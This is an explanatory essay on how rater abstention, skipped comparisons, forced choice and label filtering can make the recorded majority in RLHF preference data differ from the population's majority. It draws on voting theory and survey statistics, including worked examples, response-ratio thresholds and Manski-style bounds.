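# Abstention and quorums in human preference labelling: when the recorded majority differs from the raters' majority

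## Preference labels and the ways a rater can fail to be counted

AI developers use thousands of human judgements to help train a chatbot to give answers people like. For each judgement, a person reads a prompt and two candidate answers and says which answer is better. But many people never choose between the answers. Some skip a hard question, some call the answers equal, and some never sign up for the work. The developer counts only the recorded choices, so the winning answer can differ from the one most people would have picked.

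A *rater* is anyone, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user, whom a developer asks or allows to judge a model's answers. The wider *rater population* is everyone whose preferences the judgements should represent, including people who give no judgements. A *comparison* is a prompt with two candidate answers, and a *label* is the judgement a rater records on a comparison.

Suppose 100 raters make up the population, and the prompt asks how to contest a parking fine. Answer A is short and plain, while answer B is long and full of legal terms. Sixty raters would prefer A and forty would prefer B, so A is the *population majority*, the answer that more than half would prefer if everyone gave a preference. But only 24 of the sixty record a label, a response rate of 40%, while 30 of the forty do, a rate of 75%. The dataset therefore holds 30 labels for B and 24 for A, which makes B the *recorded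 majority*, the answer that wins among the labels the developer collected and kept. Every label matches its rater's preference, so the reversal comes entirely from the unequal response rates. How unequal they have to be depends on how close the population's split is.

Voting theorists know this problem well. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, holds that if each voter independently has a better-than-even chance of backing the better of two options, the probability that a majority vote picks that option approaches 1 as the electorate grows. Meir and Ghalme (2025), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, point out that the theorem assumes everyone votes, or at least that the decision to vote is unrelated to which option the voter prefers. When voting is voluntary and takes effort, a minority can win almost certainly if it includes more of the voters for whom that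 effort is negligible. Kirneva and Nuñez (2023), in *Legitimacy of collective decisions*, add that this can happen even when every participant votes sincerely.

### From a label to a trained model

Developers usually use preference labels to train a chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow a user's questions. Then raters label pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to give answers scores that agree with those labels. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model towards the high scores. Raters take no part in this last step, so they can't correct errors in the scores before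 those errors affect the chatbot.

The standard reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests. Each answer has a score s, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 for A gives about 73%. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. In practice, training lowers the average of −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer) over the dataset.

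For one comparison with many labels, the best fit reproduces the recorded share. With 24 labels for A and 30 for B, the fitted chance that A wins is 24/54, or 44%, and A's score is 0.22 below B's (the natural logarithm of 24/30). Labels from all 100 people would have put A 0.41 above B. The formula has no term for the 46 people who gave no label, and it treats the labels from the other 54 as draws from one shared preference.

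A real reward model fits a single set of parameters to thousands of different comparisons, so it will not match any one of them exactly. This gives little protection against bias if the same kinds of raters are missing throughout the data. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through the arithmetic for stress among raters, whose effect on labels they present as a hypothesis to test. The same arithmetic applies to abstention. Deviations that scatter around zero average out as more labels are collected, but a consistent deviation in one direction does not shrink.

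The last training step can then enlarge this distortion. In the idealised version that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, a penalty of strength λ keeps the language model near its starting point, and shifting the gap between two answers' scores by Δ multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by e^(Δ/λ). In the parking-fine example, the gap shifts by −0.63, so the odds that the model writes A rather than B fall to 53% of their value under full participation if λ = 1, and to 28% if λ = 0.5.

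### Where a preference drops out

*Abstention* here means any case where a member of the rater population contributes no usable preference on a comparison. This is broader than the parliamentary sense because it includes people who never heard of the task and people whose label the developer later deleted.

| Where the preference drops out | What remains in the data |
|---|---|
| Nobody recruits the person | Nothing, except perhaps a description of the people who were recruited |
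| The person gets the offer and does not take the task | Nothing; the labelling contractor may hold a count of invitations |
| The rater opens the comparison and skips it | A comparison with fewer labels than others, or an explicit entry if the interface logs skips |
| The rater marks a tie or "unsure" | The answer itself, if the developer keeps it |
| The user ignores a feedback button | An unrated conversation in the developer's own logs; nothing in a file of ratings |
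| The developer filters the label out | Nothing in the cleaned file; everything in the raw one, if it survives |

According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the datasets open to analysis usually contain the prompts, the candidate answers and the label, often with timestamps. They only sometimes include rater identifiers, and they often lack detailed logs of who received which task. This makes it very hard for an outsider to detect a person who declined the work or skipped one comparison out of fifty.

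Papers do better at describing the people who took part. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. For 90.4% of tasks, the papers reported how raters were recruited, but they reported raters' language proficiency for only 24.0% and their training for only 18.7%. The search favoured papers that feature human labelling prominently, so the true rates may be lower.

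Recruitment rules also give some indication of who is absent. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia with more than 40,000 comparisons and over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree for science comparisons and work experience in software engineering for code comparisons. The code labels therefore leave out the preferences of people who ask a chatbot for code because they cannot program.

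A rater can record a tie only if the answer scale includes one. Lambert gives a five-point scale with "tie" in the middle, and an eight-point scale, of a kind some early RLHF work used, that has no middle. On the eight-point scale, a rater who sees no difference must still favour one answer. This *forced choice* replaces a visible abstention with a label that looks like any other. Developers often then reduce graded answers to an A-or-B signal for training, which excludes ties unless they choose a reward model that allows them.

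Feedback buttons in a live product provide a different sort of evidence, since a thumbs-up rates a single answer rather than comparing answers. Users almost always abstain. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google, covering 372 developers and about 36,000 turns of conversation. Developers used the thumb buttons on about 200 turns, or 0.6%, which the study attributes to a lack of motivation to interrupt their work.

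Other users want to complain but do not see the button as the way to do it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports interface tests in which some participants, faced with a potentially harmful answer, at first looked for a reporting menu or a support link instead of using the thumbs. They were most likely to do this when they thought the thumbs were only a vote.

Filtering comes last, and it removes preferences that raters did give. Wang and colleagues required three to five labels per comparison. Raters chose among six grades of preference, with no tie, or answered that neither response was valid. A single answer that neither was valid removed the whole comparison, even if four other raters had a clear preference. For each remaining comparison, the team kept the three labels that agreed most and averaged them, or discarded the comparison if those three still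 differed by more than two points. The team published comparisons whose average rounded to zero but did not use them to train reward models. These rules exclude labels from careless raters, but also from a careful rater who disagrees with the other four.

Excluding some raters can change the majority verdict on a substantial share of items. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They measured how often each person gave conflicting scores to similar prompts. Removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also scored prompts as more harmful, by about 13 points on average. The raters scored individual prompts rather than comparing pairs of answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues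 leave open whether the filtered data would produce a better reward model.

### Quorums

Assemblies have long guarded against low turnout with a *quorum*, a minimum that a vote must reach before its result counts. A *participation quorum* sets a minimum number of votes, or of labels in preference labelling. An *approval quorum* sets a minimum number of votes for the winning option.

Flater (2024), in *Measuring social consensus*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes between counting the members present and counting only those who do not abstain. If five raters open a comparison and two skip it, the comparison meets a quorum of five on the first count but not on the second. Flater treats a result below the quorum as null, which indicates a lack of evidence rather than disagreement among people.

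A participation quorum checks only how many people gave a label. In the parking-fine example, 54 of 100 did, so the comparison passes a quorum of one half, and B still wins.

### Three cases of missing labels

How much harm missing labels do depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases.

In the mildest case, labels are lost for reasons unrelated to the raters or their choices, as when a server fault deletes one label in ten at random. The recorded share of labels for A is still right on average, but the developer has fewer labels and therefore more chance error. Such labels are called *missing completely at random*.

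The next case is confusingly called *missing at random*. Whether a label is missing depends on traits that the dataset records, but among people who share those traits, it doesn't depend on their preference. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in the parking-fine example read English as a second language. Fifty of them prefer the plain answer A, and long texts put them off, so only 30% respond, whichever answer they prefer. Of the 40 native readers, 10 prefer A, and 90% respond, again regardless of preference. That yields 15 + 9 = 24 labels for A and 3 + 27 = 30 for B, the same totals as above. If the dataset records first language, an analyst can weight each group by its true size and recover the 60 to 40 majority for A. Without that field, the analyst can't make this correction. Papers mostly leave out details like language background, though the developer may still have them.

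In the worst case, called *missing not at random*, whether a preference goes unrecorded depends on the preference itself, even among people with the same recorded traits. This is *informative abstention*. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a study of training on user conversations, reports that only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, because users often end the conversation once they are satisfied. A tally of comments would therefore make the model look worse than its users find it.

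Abstention can also make the ratings too favourable, as when a user who gets a harmful answer looks for a support link instead of clicking thumbs-down. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude may be more likely to rate answers that were notably helpful or notably bad, which would leave middling answers underrepresented. It therefore warns against comparing rates among rated conversations with rates in general traffic. Knowing that abstention is informative is not enough to tell which answer it favours.

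The labels alone also cannot show which case applies. The same 30 and 24 could come from a population with a language barrier, or from 100 native readers where those who liked A thought the choice too obvious to bother with.

### Two separate questions

Whether the recorded majority differs from the population majority is a factual question, even when answering it is impractical. Whether the majority is the right target is a separate question, which arises, for instance, when sixty people mildly prefer an answer that the other forty find insulting. Full participation would answer only the first question. A developer who stops relying on majorities, say by giving experts more weight, still has to ask which experts didn't give a label.

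Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels reflect no preference. One rater in the data they studied scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. If that rater had skipped the item, no preference would have gone uncounted. If most people have no preference on a comparison, there may be no population majority for the labels to misstate.

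## Calculating when missing labels can reverse a majority

Meir (2025), in *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice*, describes a vote between A and B in which 60% of the population supports A. If many of A's supporters know less about the issue or find it harder to vote, B's supporters can turn out in greater numbers and win. The result affects everyone, including people who didn't vote.

The majority in the parking-fine labels reversed in the same way. The calculations below assume 1,000 raters, of whom 600 prefer answer A and 400 prefer answer B. Half of those who prefer A respond, giving A 300 labels, and 80% of those who prefer B respond, giving B 320. B is therefore the recorded majority by 20 labels. A's recorded share is 300/620, or 48.4%, although 60% of the raters prefer it.

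### The response ratio that reverses a result

Let p be the share of the population that prefers A, and let r_A and r_B be the response rates of the people who prefer each answer. In a population of N people, the developer collects about N × p × r_A labels for A and N × (1 − p) × r_B labels for B. B wins if the second number is larger. Dividing both numbers by N × (1 − p) × r_A turns that condition into

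r_B / r_A > p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the population's odds in favour of A, which are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for a 60% majority. The ratio of response rates in the example is 80/50, or 1.6, so A loses. If B's supporters had responded at 75%, the two answers would have tied at 300 labels each.

The condition doesn't depend on N or the overall level of response. Response rates of 5% and 8% would produce 30 labels for A and 32 for B, so B would still wrongly win. Doubling everyone's response rate, say with better pay, therefore doubles the number of labels but doesn't prevent the reversal. However, a response rate can't exceed 100%, so B cannot win if A's supporters respond often enough.

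| Share of the population preferring A | B wins if its supporters' response rate exceeds A's by more than this factor | B cannot win if A's supporters respond at this rate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 | 96% |
| 55% | 1.22 | 82% |
| 60% | 1.50 | 67% |
| 70% | 2.33 | 43% |
| 80% | 4.00 | 25% |
| 90% | 9.00 | 11% |

A small difference in response rates can reverse a close majority. If 51% of raters prefer one answer, the recorded majority reverses when 50% of them submit a label and 53% of the other raters do. Ordinary differences in effort or interest could easily produce that gap. To reverse a 90% majority, the minority would have to be more than nine times as likely to respond.

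The developer doesn't know p and has to work backwards from the labels. Dividing the number of labels for an answer by its supporters' response rate gives the number of supporters, so 300 labels at a response rate of 0.5 imply 600 supporters. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, start from the same step in their analysis of customer ratings, where satisfaction affects whether a customer leaves a rating. In the example, B is the population majority only if 320/r_B is greater than 300/r_A, so r_B/r_A must be below 320/300, or about 1.07.

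Dividing the winner's label count by the loser's shows how much likelier the winner's supporters must have been to respond for the recorded majority to be wrong. For a record of 320 to 300, they must have been more than 7% likelier to respond than the loser's supporters, and for 400 to 220, more than 82% likelier. The developer still has to judge whether a gap of that size is plausible, but that is easier than guessing p from nothing.

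### How far the recorded share moves

To find the size of the error, give every member of the population two numbers. R is 1 if the person responds and 0 otherwise. G is 1 if the person prefers A and 0 if the person prefers B. The average of G over all 1,000 people is the population share, 0.60, and the average of R is the overall response rate, 0.62. The recorded share is the average of R × G (300 people in 1,000, or 0.30) divided by the average of R. Subtracting the population share from it gives an identity:

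recorded share − population share = covariance of R and G / average of R

The covariance is the average of R × G minus the product of their averages. Here that is 0.30 − 0.62 × 0.60 = −0.072. Dividing by 0.62 gives −0.116, which is the drop from 60% to 48.4%. A falls below half because this drop of 11.6 points is larger than its 10-point margin above 50%.

With two answers, the covariance also equals p × (1 − p) × (r_A − r_B), which is 0.24 × (−0.30) in the example. It is zero when the two groups respond equally often, however low the response rate.

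Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrites the same error as a product of three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between responding and preferring A, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The second depends only on f, the fraction of the population that responds, and falls to zero when everyone responds. The third, σ, is the standard deviation of the preferences, which equals √(p(1 − p)) and is largest when the population splits evenly. For the 1,000 raters, the product is −0.303 × 0.783 × 0.490, which again equals −0.116.

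The formula is algebraic, so it holds regardless of why people respond or abstain. But it requires respondents to record their actual preferences. Careless or inconsistent labels add further errors.

### Why a large biased sample can be worse than a small random one

Under simple random sampling, ρ is typically about 1/√N in size, so it shrinks toward zero as the population grows. When people choose whether to respond, nothing makes ρ shrink in this way. Meng's "Law of Large Populations" states that if ρ stays fixed, the error grows in proportion to √N, measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size. The error in the example is 9.6 such standard errors. With 100,000 raters and the same response rates, it would be about 96.

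Meng expresses this loss of accuracy as an *effective sample size*, the size of the random sample that would have the same mean squared error. For the 620 labels it is about 18. The share estimated from those labels is off by 11.6 points, and an estimate from a random sample of 18 people from this population is typically off by 11 or 12.

A random sample of 18 is still better for identifying the winner, because its errors fall on both sides of 60%. It would put A ahead about 74% of the time and tie 13% of the time. The error in the 620 labels favours B and is large enough to put B ahead.

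Meng's best-known illustration comes from the 2016 US presidential election. At a rough guess, the polls in the final weeks may together have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Comparing a large online survey with the official results suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for supporters of Donald Trump. With that correlation, 2.3 million responses give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400. Treating them as a random sample would give a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, but the margin for a random sample of 400 is about 5 points.

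A correlation of −0.005 can matter when the response rate is 1%. In Meng's calculation, it corresponds to a response rate 0.1 percentage points lower among Trump supporters than among everyone else, or about 0.95% against 1.05%. Everyone else is then about 11% more likely to respond, which is enough to reverse a Trump majority of up to 52.5%. Anyone who uses Meng's formula on preference labels should therefore convert ρ to response rates before calling it small.

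The larger dataset is sometimes the better one. Meng also compares administrative records that cover 80% of the population with a 1% survey that has a 60% response rate. If the same kind of self-selection affects both, the records are far more accurate. Their ρ would have to be about 26 times the survey's before the survey was the better choice.

A developer cannot calculate ρ from the labels alone, because every rater who left one has R = 1. Pollsters can calculate it after an election, when the official count shows the true shares. Preference labelling has no such count, so the developer has to find out separately what at least some of the raters who left no label prefer.

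### More raters, more certainty in the wrong answer

Suppose the 60% majority and the two response rates stay the same, and each rater decides independently whether to respond. Adding raters then makes B more likely to lead, because chance affects the result less. With 100 raters, B leads about 63% of the time, A leads about 29%, and the rest are ties. B leads about 91% of the time with 1,000 raters and more than 99.99% of the time with 10,000.

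The usual confidence interval doesn't account for bias from missing labels, so collecting more labels can make an analyst more confident in the wrong winner. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With 300 labels for A and 320 for B, the 95% interval for A's share runs from 44.5% to 52.3%, which includes 50%, so a careful analyst would call the comparison undecided. With 30,000 and 32,000, the interval runs from 48.0% to 48.8%, and the same analyst would declare B the clear winner. Both intervals exclude A's true share of 60%.

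Developers seldom collect hundreds of labels on one comparison. Wang and colleagues, for example, required three to five. With three labels drawn from the unequal responders in the example, B wins about 52% of the time, compared with 35% if both groups responded equally. An analyst would see nothing unusual in a single comparison, but the bias remains when developers train a reward model on thousands of them.

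These calculations hold the response rates fixed as the population grows. In some of the models that Meir and Ghalme analyse, the rates fall as the population grows because each person is less likely to decide the result. Eventually, only people who lose nothing by voting take part.

### Bounds that assume nothing about the silent raters

A developer who has no idea why people stayed silent can still calculate which population majorities are possible. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply a method that Manski published in 1989 to election polls. Let f be the response rate, q the recorded share for A, and s the unknown share of silent people who prefer A. The population share is the weighted average of the two groups:

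p = f × q + (1 − f) × s

If we assume nothing about the people who did not respond, s can be anything from 0 to 1, so p lies between f × q (when s = 0) and f × q + 1 − f (when s = 1). The gap between these *worst-case bounds* is 1 − f, the share who did not respond.

In the example, f is 0.62 and q is 0.484, so the population share for A lies between 30% and 68%. The counts make the reason plain. The developer has 300 labels for A and has heard nothing from 380 people, so A's supporters number at least 300 and at most 680. Half of 1,000 falls inside that range, and the majority is undetermined. Each possible share corresponds to a pair of response rates that would have produced the same record:

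| Possible population share for A | Response rate of A's supporters | Response rate of B's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 46% |
| 48.4% | 62% | 62% |
| 50% | 60% | 64% |
| 60% (the true share) | 50% | 80% |
| 68% | 44% | 100% |

The first and last rows are extreme because they require everyone on one side to respond. The third row is the worrying one, because response rates of 60% and 64% would be hard to tell apart in practice. Any larger gap in the same direction makes A the true majority.

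The bounds also show when a record is *safe*, meaning that no preferences among the silent raters could overturn it. A record favouring A is safe when f × q is above one half, meaning that more than half of all raters gave A their label. Equivalently, A's lead in labels must be larger than the number of silent raters. With 620 responses from 1,000 people, A would need at least 501 labels, or about 81% of those recorded. At a response rate of 80%, the winner needs more than 62.5% of the labels, and at 90% it needs more than 55.6%. If half the population or fewer respond, even a unanimous record is not safe.

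Few preference datasets could pass this test if the rater population is everyone who uses a chatbot. Election polls fail it too. Dominitz and Manski discuss a national poll that *The New York Times* and Siena College ran in the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 took part, a response rate of about 1.4%. They reported a margin of sampling error of 2.8 points. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Trump, but the worst-case bounds for that share run from below 1% to above 99%.

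The test is more useful for a single stage of the process. Suppose a developer shows a comparison to 100 raters, of whom 52 choose A, 40 choose B and 8 skip. A's lead of 12 is larger than the 8 skips, so the skips cannot have reversed the majority among those 100 people. Joining the panel is a separate stage with its own response rate, and the 100 raters may not resemble the people who never joined.

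Dominitz and Manski recommend that pollsters who know nothing about non-respondents report the midpoint of the bounds, because it minimises the largest possible squared error. In the example, the midpoint is 49%. It is always on the same side of one half as the recorded share, so it cannot correct a recorded majority that differs from the population's, but it is a fairer estimate of a narrow lead. Dominitz and Manski also propose a *total margin of error*, the square root of the largest possible mean squared error, which covers error from both chance and non-response. For the 620 labels it is 19.04 points. With 62,000 labels and the same response rate it is still 19.00 points, because more labels reduce only the error due to chance.

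Graded labels on a scale from 1 to M can be bounded in the same way. Chen and colleagues calculate the lower bound by giving everyone who didn't respond the lowest score, and the upper bound by giving them the highest. Suppose raters use a five-point scale from "B is much better" to "A is much better", 62% respond, and the recorded average is 2.9. The population average then lies between about 2.2 and 3.7. Because this range includes the neutral score of 3, the population average could favour either A or B. Chen and colleagues prove that these bounds are *sharp*, meaning that no narrower range is justified without more information or assumptions.

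A developer could narrow the range by making an assumption about the silent raters, but the narrower range may exclude the true value. Suppose the developer assumes that the silent raters are not very one-sided and that between 30% and 70% of them prefer A. The range for the whole population then narrows to between 41% and 57%. But in the example, 300 of the 380 silent raters (79%) prefer A, and the true value is 60%. A more modest use of the same arithmetic is to calculate how many silent raters must prefer A for it to be the true majority. In the example, more than 200 of the 380 must prefer it, or about 53%. The developer can then ask whether there is good reason to believe that the actual share is lower.

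### How much abstention a known majority can survive

Sometimes a developer has a good estimate of the population's split, perhaps from an earlier study with nearly full participation, and wants to know how many people can abstain from a new round of labelling before the majority could lose its recorded lead. The worst case is that everyone who abstains prefers the majority option, A. With 600 supporters of A and 400 of B, A keeps its lead as long as fewer than 200 people abstain, or under 20% of the population. In general, a majority with share p is certain to keep its lead if the abstention rate is below 2p − 1. That limit is 10% for a 55% majority and 2% for a 51% majority.

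Meir makes the same point with an abstention rate of at most 8%, well within the 20-point gap between A and B. Meir also gives the best case, in which the voters are a random sample of the population. If half of a population of one million votes, B's chance of winning is then negligible. So 50% abstention can be harmless while 21% can reverse the same majority, and a developer cannot tell from the abstention rate alone which situation applies.

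### An estimate from company votes

To show that reversals happen in practice, Meir cites an estimate that more than 3% of company board decisions would flip if the entire board voted. But the cited paper studies shareholder votes on proposals at company meetings, not votes by boards of directors.

Meir's percentage also needs correcting. Meir cites the 2020 version of *Free-Riders and Underdogs* (Zachariadis, Cvijanovic and Groen-Xu), which covers about 2,300 shareholder proposals on corporate governance at US firms from 2003 to 2011. It puts the average probability that the outcome went against the majority of all shareholders at 13%, and reports figures of 3% to 4% only for other kinds of proposal, such as those from management. Meir's number is closer to the 3.7% in an earlier draft (Cvijanović, Groen-Xu and Zachariadis, 2019), which also reports the 73% participation rate that Meir quotes.

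The estimated percentage of flipped votes has changed between versions of *Freeriders and Underdogs*. The December 2025 version (Zachariadis, Cvijanovic and Groen-Xu, 2025) analyses 65,022 proposals at US firms and 98,242 elsewhere, and estimates 14% and 11% respectively. The 2020 version estimated 4% for management proposals, while the 2025 version estimates 26% for management proposals on restructuring. The European Corporate Governance Institute lists another abstract for the paper (Zachariadis, Cvijanović and Groen-Xu, 2020), which gives no percentage of flipped votes but reports that unequal participation shifts the decision cutoff by 0.176.

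These figures are estimates from a model, not from asking the shareholders who didn't vote what they wanted. The researchers assume that shareholders weigh the cost of voting against the benefit of winning and the chance of deciding the result. They then estimate the preferences that would best reproduce the recorded votes, and simulate the vote with full participation. The 2020 version estimates that, among shareholders free to abstain, 98% of those who disagreed with the majority of committed voters took part, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Under the reversal condition, that ratio of 1.7 is enough to reverse a majority of up to 63% within this group, though the committed voters make it harder to reverse the whole vote.

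The estimates make reversals look plausible in real votes, but they are a poor guide to how often missing labels reverse a majority of raters. In the model, shareholders know how the committed voters lean, and many abstain because their side seems likely to win without them. A rater who sees only a prompt and two answers doesn't know how other raters lean.

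## Why people abstain, and which reasons apply to raters

Voting theorists have attributed abstention to ignorance, weak preferences and the time and effort voting takes, and they disagree about whether it makes a majority vote worse or better. These theories are about voters, so we have to check whether each one applies to people judging chatbot answers.

### The calculus of voting

In 1957 Anthony Downs pointed out that voting is hard to explain as a way of getting what one wants. One vote matters only if it decides the result, which almost never happens in a large election, while the trip to the polls always takes time. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook later added a sense of duty to the account. In the version that Meir and Ghalme use, a person votes if

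p × V + D ≥ G

Here p is *pivotality*, the chance that one vote decides the outcome, and V is the benefit to the voter if their side wins. D is the value they place on doing their duty, and G is the cost of voting, including the effort of becoming informed. If winning is worth £100 to someone and their chance of deciding the result is one in 10,000, p × V is one penny. Without a sense of duty, that person votes only if it costs them a penny or less.

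Meir and Ghalme combine D, V and G into one number, the *effective cost* c = (G − D)/V, which they set to zero if duty (D) exceeds the cost (G). A person votes if c is no greater than p. *Core voters* have an effective cost of zero, so they vote however small p is.

Two *support functions* describe how costs are distributed on each side. The function s_A(c) gives the share of the population that prefers A and has an effective cost of at most c, and s_B(c) does the same for B. Everyone shares one belief about pivotality, so a single cost threshold separates voters from abstainers. The vote is in *equilibrium* at a threshold c if, when everyone with an effective cost of at most c votes, the resulting turnout and margin lead people to believe that their pivotality is exactly c.

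In Meir and Ghalme's worked example, 60% of the population prefers A. One in six of these people is a core voter, and the others have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The numbers fit a B side made up entirely of core voters. In a population of 1,000, a threshold of c then gives A 100 + 500c votes and B 400, so the two sides tie at c = 0.6. Meir and Ghalme call a threshold that produces a tie a *pivot point*.

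### When only core voters take part

Suppose people correctly judge how likely their vote is to decide the result. Even when 800 voters are evenly split on average, the chance of an exact tie is only about 2.8%. That chance falls towards zero as the electorate grows, and it falls exponentially if one side has a clear lead. Meir and Ghalme call this *strongly vanishing pivotality*, and they prove that in a large population only the core voters then take part, provided there are some. In the example, B wins by 400 votes to 100 although 60% of the population prefers A.

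In this equilibrium, called *trivial*, the side with more core voters wins with a probability that approaches 1, regardless of what everyone else prefers.

A high cost of voting does not stop the majority's choice from winning if the people who always vote are a fair sample of the electorate. Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada (2025), in *No Midcost Democracy*, assume that these committed voters are as likely as anyone else to prefer A, the majority's choice, and that all other voters face the same cost. When that cost is high, only the committed voters take part, and A wins. A also wins when the cost is negligible. At intermediate costs, there can be equilibria where supporters of the other option, B, vote at a higher rate than A's supporters, so both sides expect the same number of votes and are equally likely to win. Making participation somewhat easier can therefore make the outcome less reliable,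 at least among people who weigh their chance of deciding it.

### Near-ties and the threshold for a reliable majority

Real turnout is much higher than the trivial equilibrium predicts, so Meir and Ghalme also allow people to overestimate their pivotality. Voters may believe they matter in a close race however many people vote, or they may care more about larger elections. Meir and Ghalme call a belief *tie-sensitive* if, when a tie is expected, believed pivotality stays above some fixed level as the electorate grows. If believed pivotality still vanishes whenever there is a clear margin, new equilibria appear. These must be close to the pivot points, because people who find voting a burden would stay at home if one side had a comfortable lead.

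One such belief sets pivotality at 1/(m√n), with a maximum of 1, where n is the number of voters and m is the winning margin as a share of the votes. Solving the example for 1,000 people gives three equilibria:

| Cost threshold | Expected votes for A | Expected votes for B | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 146 | 400 | almost 0% |
| 0.49 | 344 | 400 | 2% |
| 0.68 | 442 | 400 | 93% |

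The middle equilibrium is unstable. If a few more of A's supporters vote, the race tightens, more people think their vote counts, and turnout climbs to the level in the bottom row. If a few drop out, turnout falls to the level in the top row. Both outcomes are stable, so the same population with the same beliefs can end up with either winner.

Even in the bottom row, A is not certain to win, and a larger population may not help. Meir and Ghalme study beliefs of the form 1/(m^α × n^β), where α measures how strongly believed pivotality responds to the margin and β how strongly it responds to the number of voters. In an equilibrium near a pivot point c*, this belief has to equal roughly c*, which fixes the margin. The leader's expected lead is m × n votes, and chance moves the result by about √n votes. Dividing the first by the second gives

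lead / chance variation ≈ c*^(−1/α) × n^(1/2 − β/α)

If α is greater than 2β, the exponent on n is positive, so the lead becomes large relative to random variation and the leader's probability of winning approaches 1. If α is less than 2β, the lead becomes small relative to random variation and each side's probability of winning approaches one half. If α equals 2β, the ratio approaches a constant. The belief in the table has α = 1 and β = ½, so the ratio tends to 1/0.6 and A's probability of winning tends to 95%.

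With 1,000 people and β = ½, A leads by about 180 votes in the equilibrium above the pivot point when α = 2. When α = ½, A's expected lead is under three votes, and A wins only about 54% of the time.

Meir and Ghalme give the threshold correctly as α = 2β in their October 2025 text, but they swap the two sides in the sentence and table that apply it. Their lemma implies the direction given here, and in their simulation A's chance of winning rises with α. Ghalme and Meir also say in the abstract of the earlier version, *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2024), that a strong dependence on the margin leaves the winner in doubt.

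The leader in these results is whichever side is ahead at that turnout. In the example, A, the population majority, leads above the pivot point, but the minority can be ahead if the support functions cross more than once.

### Leaving the decision to people who know more

The time and effort of voting can't explain every abstention. In the 1994 Illinois elections, about 3.1 million people voted for governor, but only 2.1 million voted on a proposed amendment to the state constitution, which was listed first on the ballot. Nearly a million people had already made the trip and still skipped the amendment. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) explains how this could be rational even when voting takes no time or effort.

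In their main example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative whose cost is either high or low. Everyone wants the status quo if the cost is high and the alternative if it is low. At least one voter knows the cost, and the uninformed voters think there is a 90% chance that it is high.

If all the uninformed voters back the status quo, as it seems obvious they should, an uninformed ballot can change the result only when the cost is low and the status quo is the wrong choice. When the cost is high, the informed voters also back the status quo, so the vote is unanimous and no single ballot matters. The informed voters take the other side only when the cost is low. If all the uninformed voters backed the alternative instead, their votes would matter only when the alternative was wrong.

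If the other uninformed voters abstain, an uninformed person can affect the result only when there is exactly one informed voter, and then only by cancelling that person's correct vote. Because of this effect, called the *swing voter's curse*, abstaining is strictly better than voting either way, even for someone who is 90% sure of the answer.

The full model adds partisans, who back one side whatever the facts. Some uninformed voters then support the side with fewer partisans to cancel the imbalance, and the others abstain. Feddersen and Pesendorfer give an example with 36% partisans on one side, 28% on the other, and 36% independents, of whom one in ten is informed. In this example, about 24% of the electorate abstains. In large elections, the winner is almost always the one a fully informed electorate would have chosen.

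Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey tested the theory in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*. Their uninformed participants did not fully compensate for partisans, but turnout, margins and decision quality were close to the theory's predictions.

In practice, some people are better informed than others, and knowledge is a matter of degree. McMurray's *Aggregating Information by Voting* describes the dilemma of a voter with a tentative opinion, who would withhold some evidence by abstaining but knows that many others are better informed.

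In labelling, then, a recorded majority can differ from the population majority and still be the better guide. Suppose 100 raters compare two pieces of code. Ten can see that A works and B doesn't, and the other ninety would pick B because it looks tidier. B wins 90 to 10 if everyone votes, but A wins 10 to 0 if the ninety skip. The argument depends on the raters sharing a goal, in this case working code. It doesn't apply when they have different tastes in tone or length, because one rater's vote then doesn't show what another prefers.

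### Caring more and voting more

Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, defend abstention on matters of taste. Suppose 51% of people slightly prefer A and 49% strongly prefer B. If everyone has to vote, A wins, although B would produce more total benefit. Krishna and Morgan prove that when voting is voluntary and takes time or effort, turnout adjusts so that the option with the greater total benefit almost certainly wins a large election.

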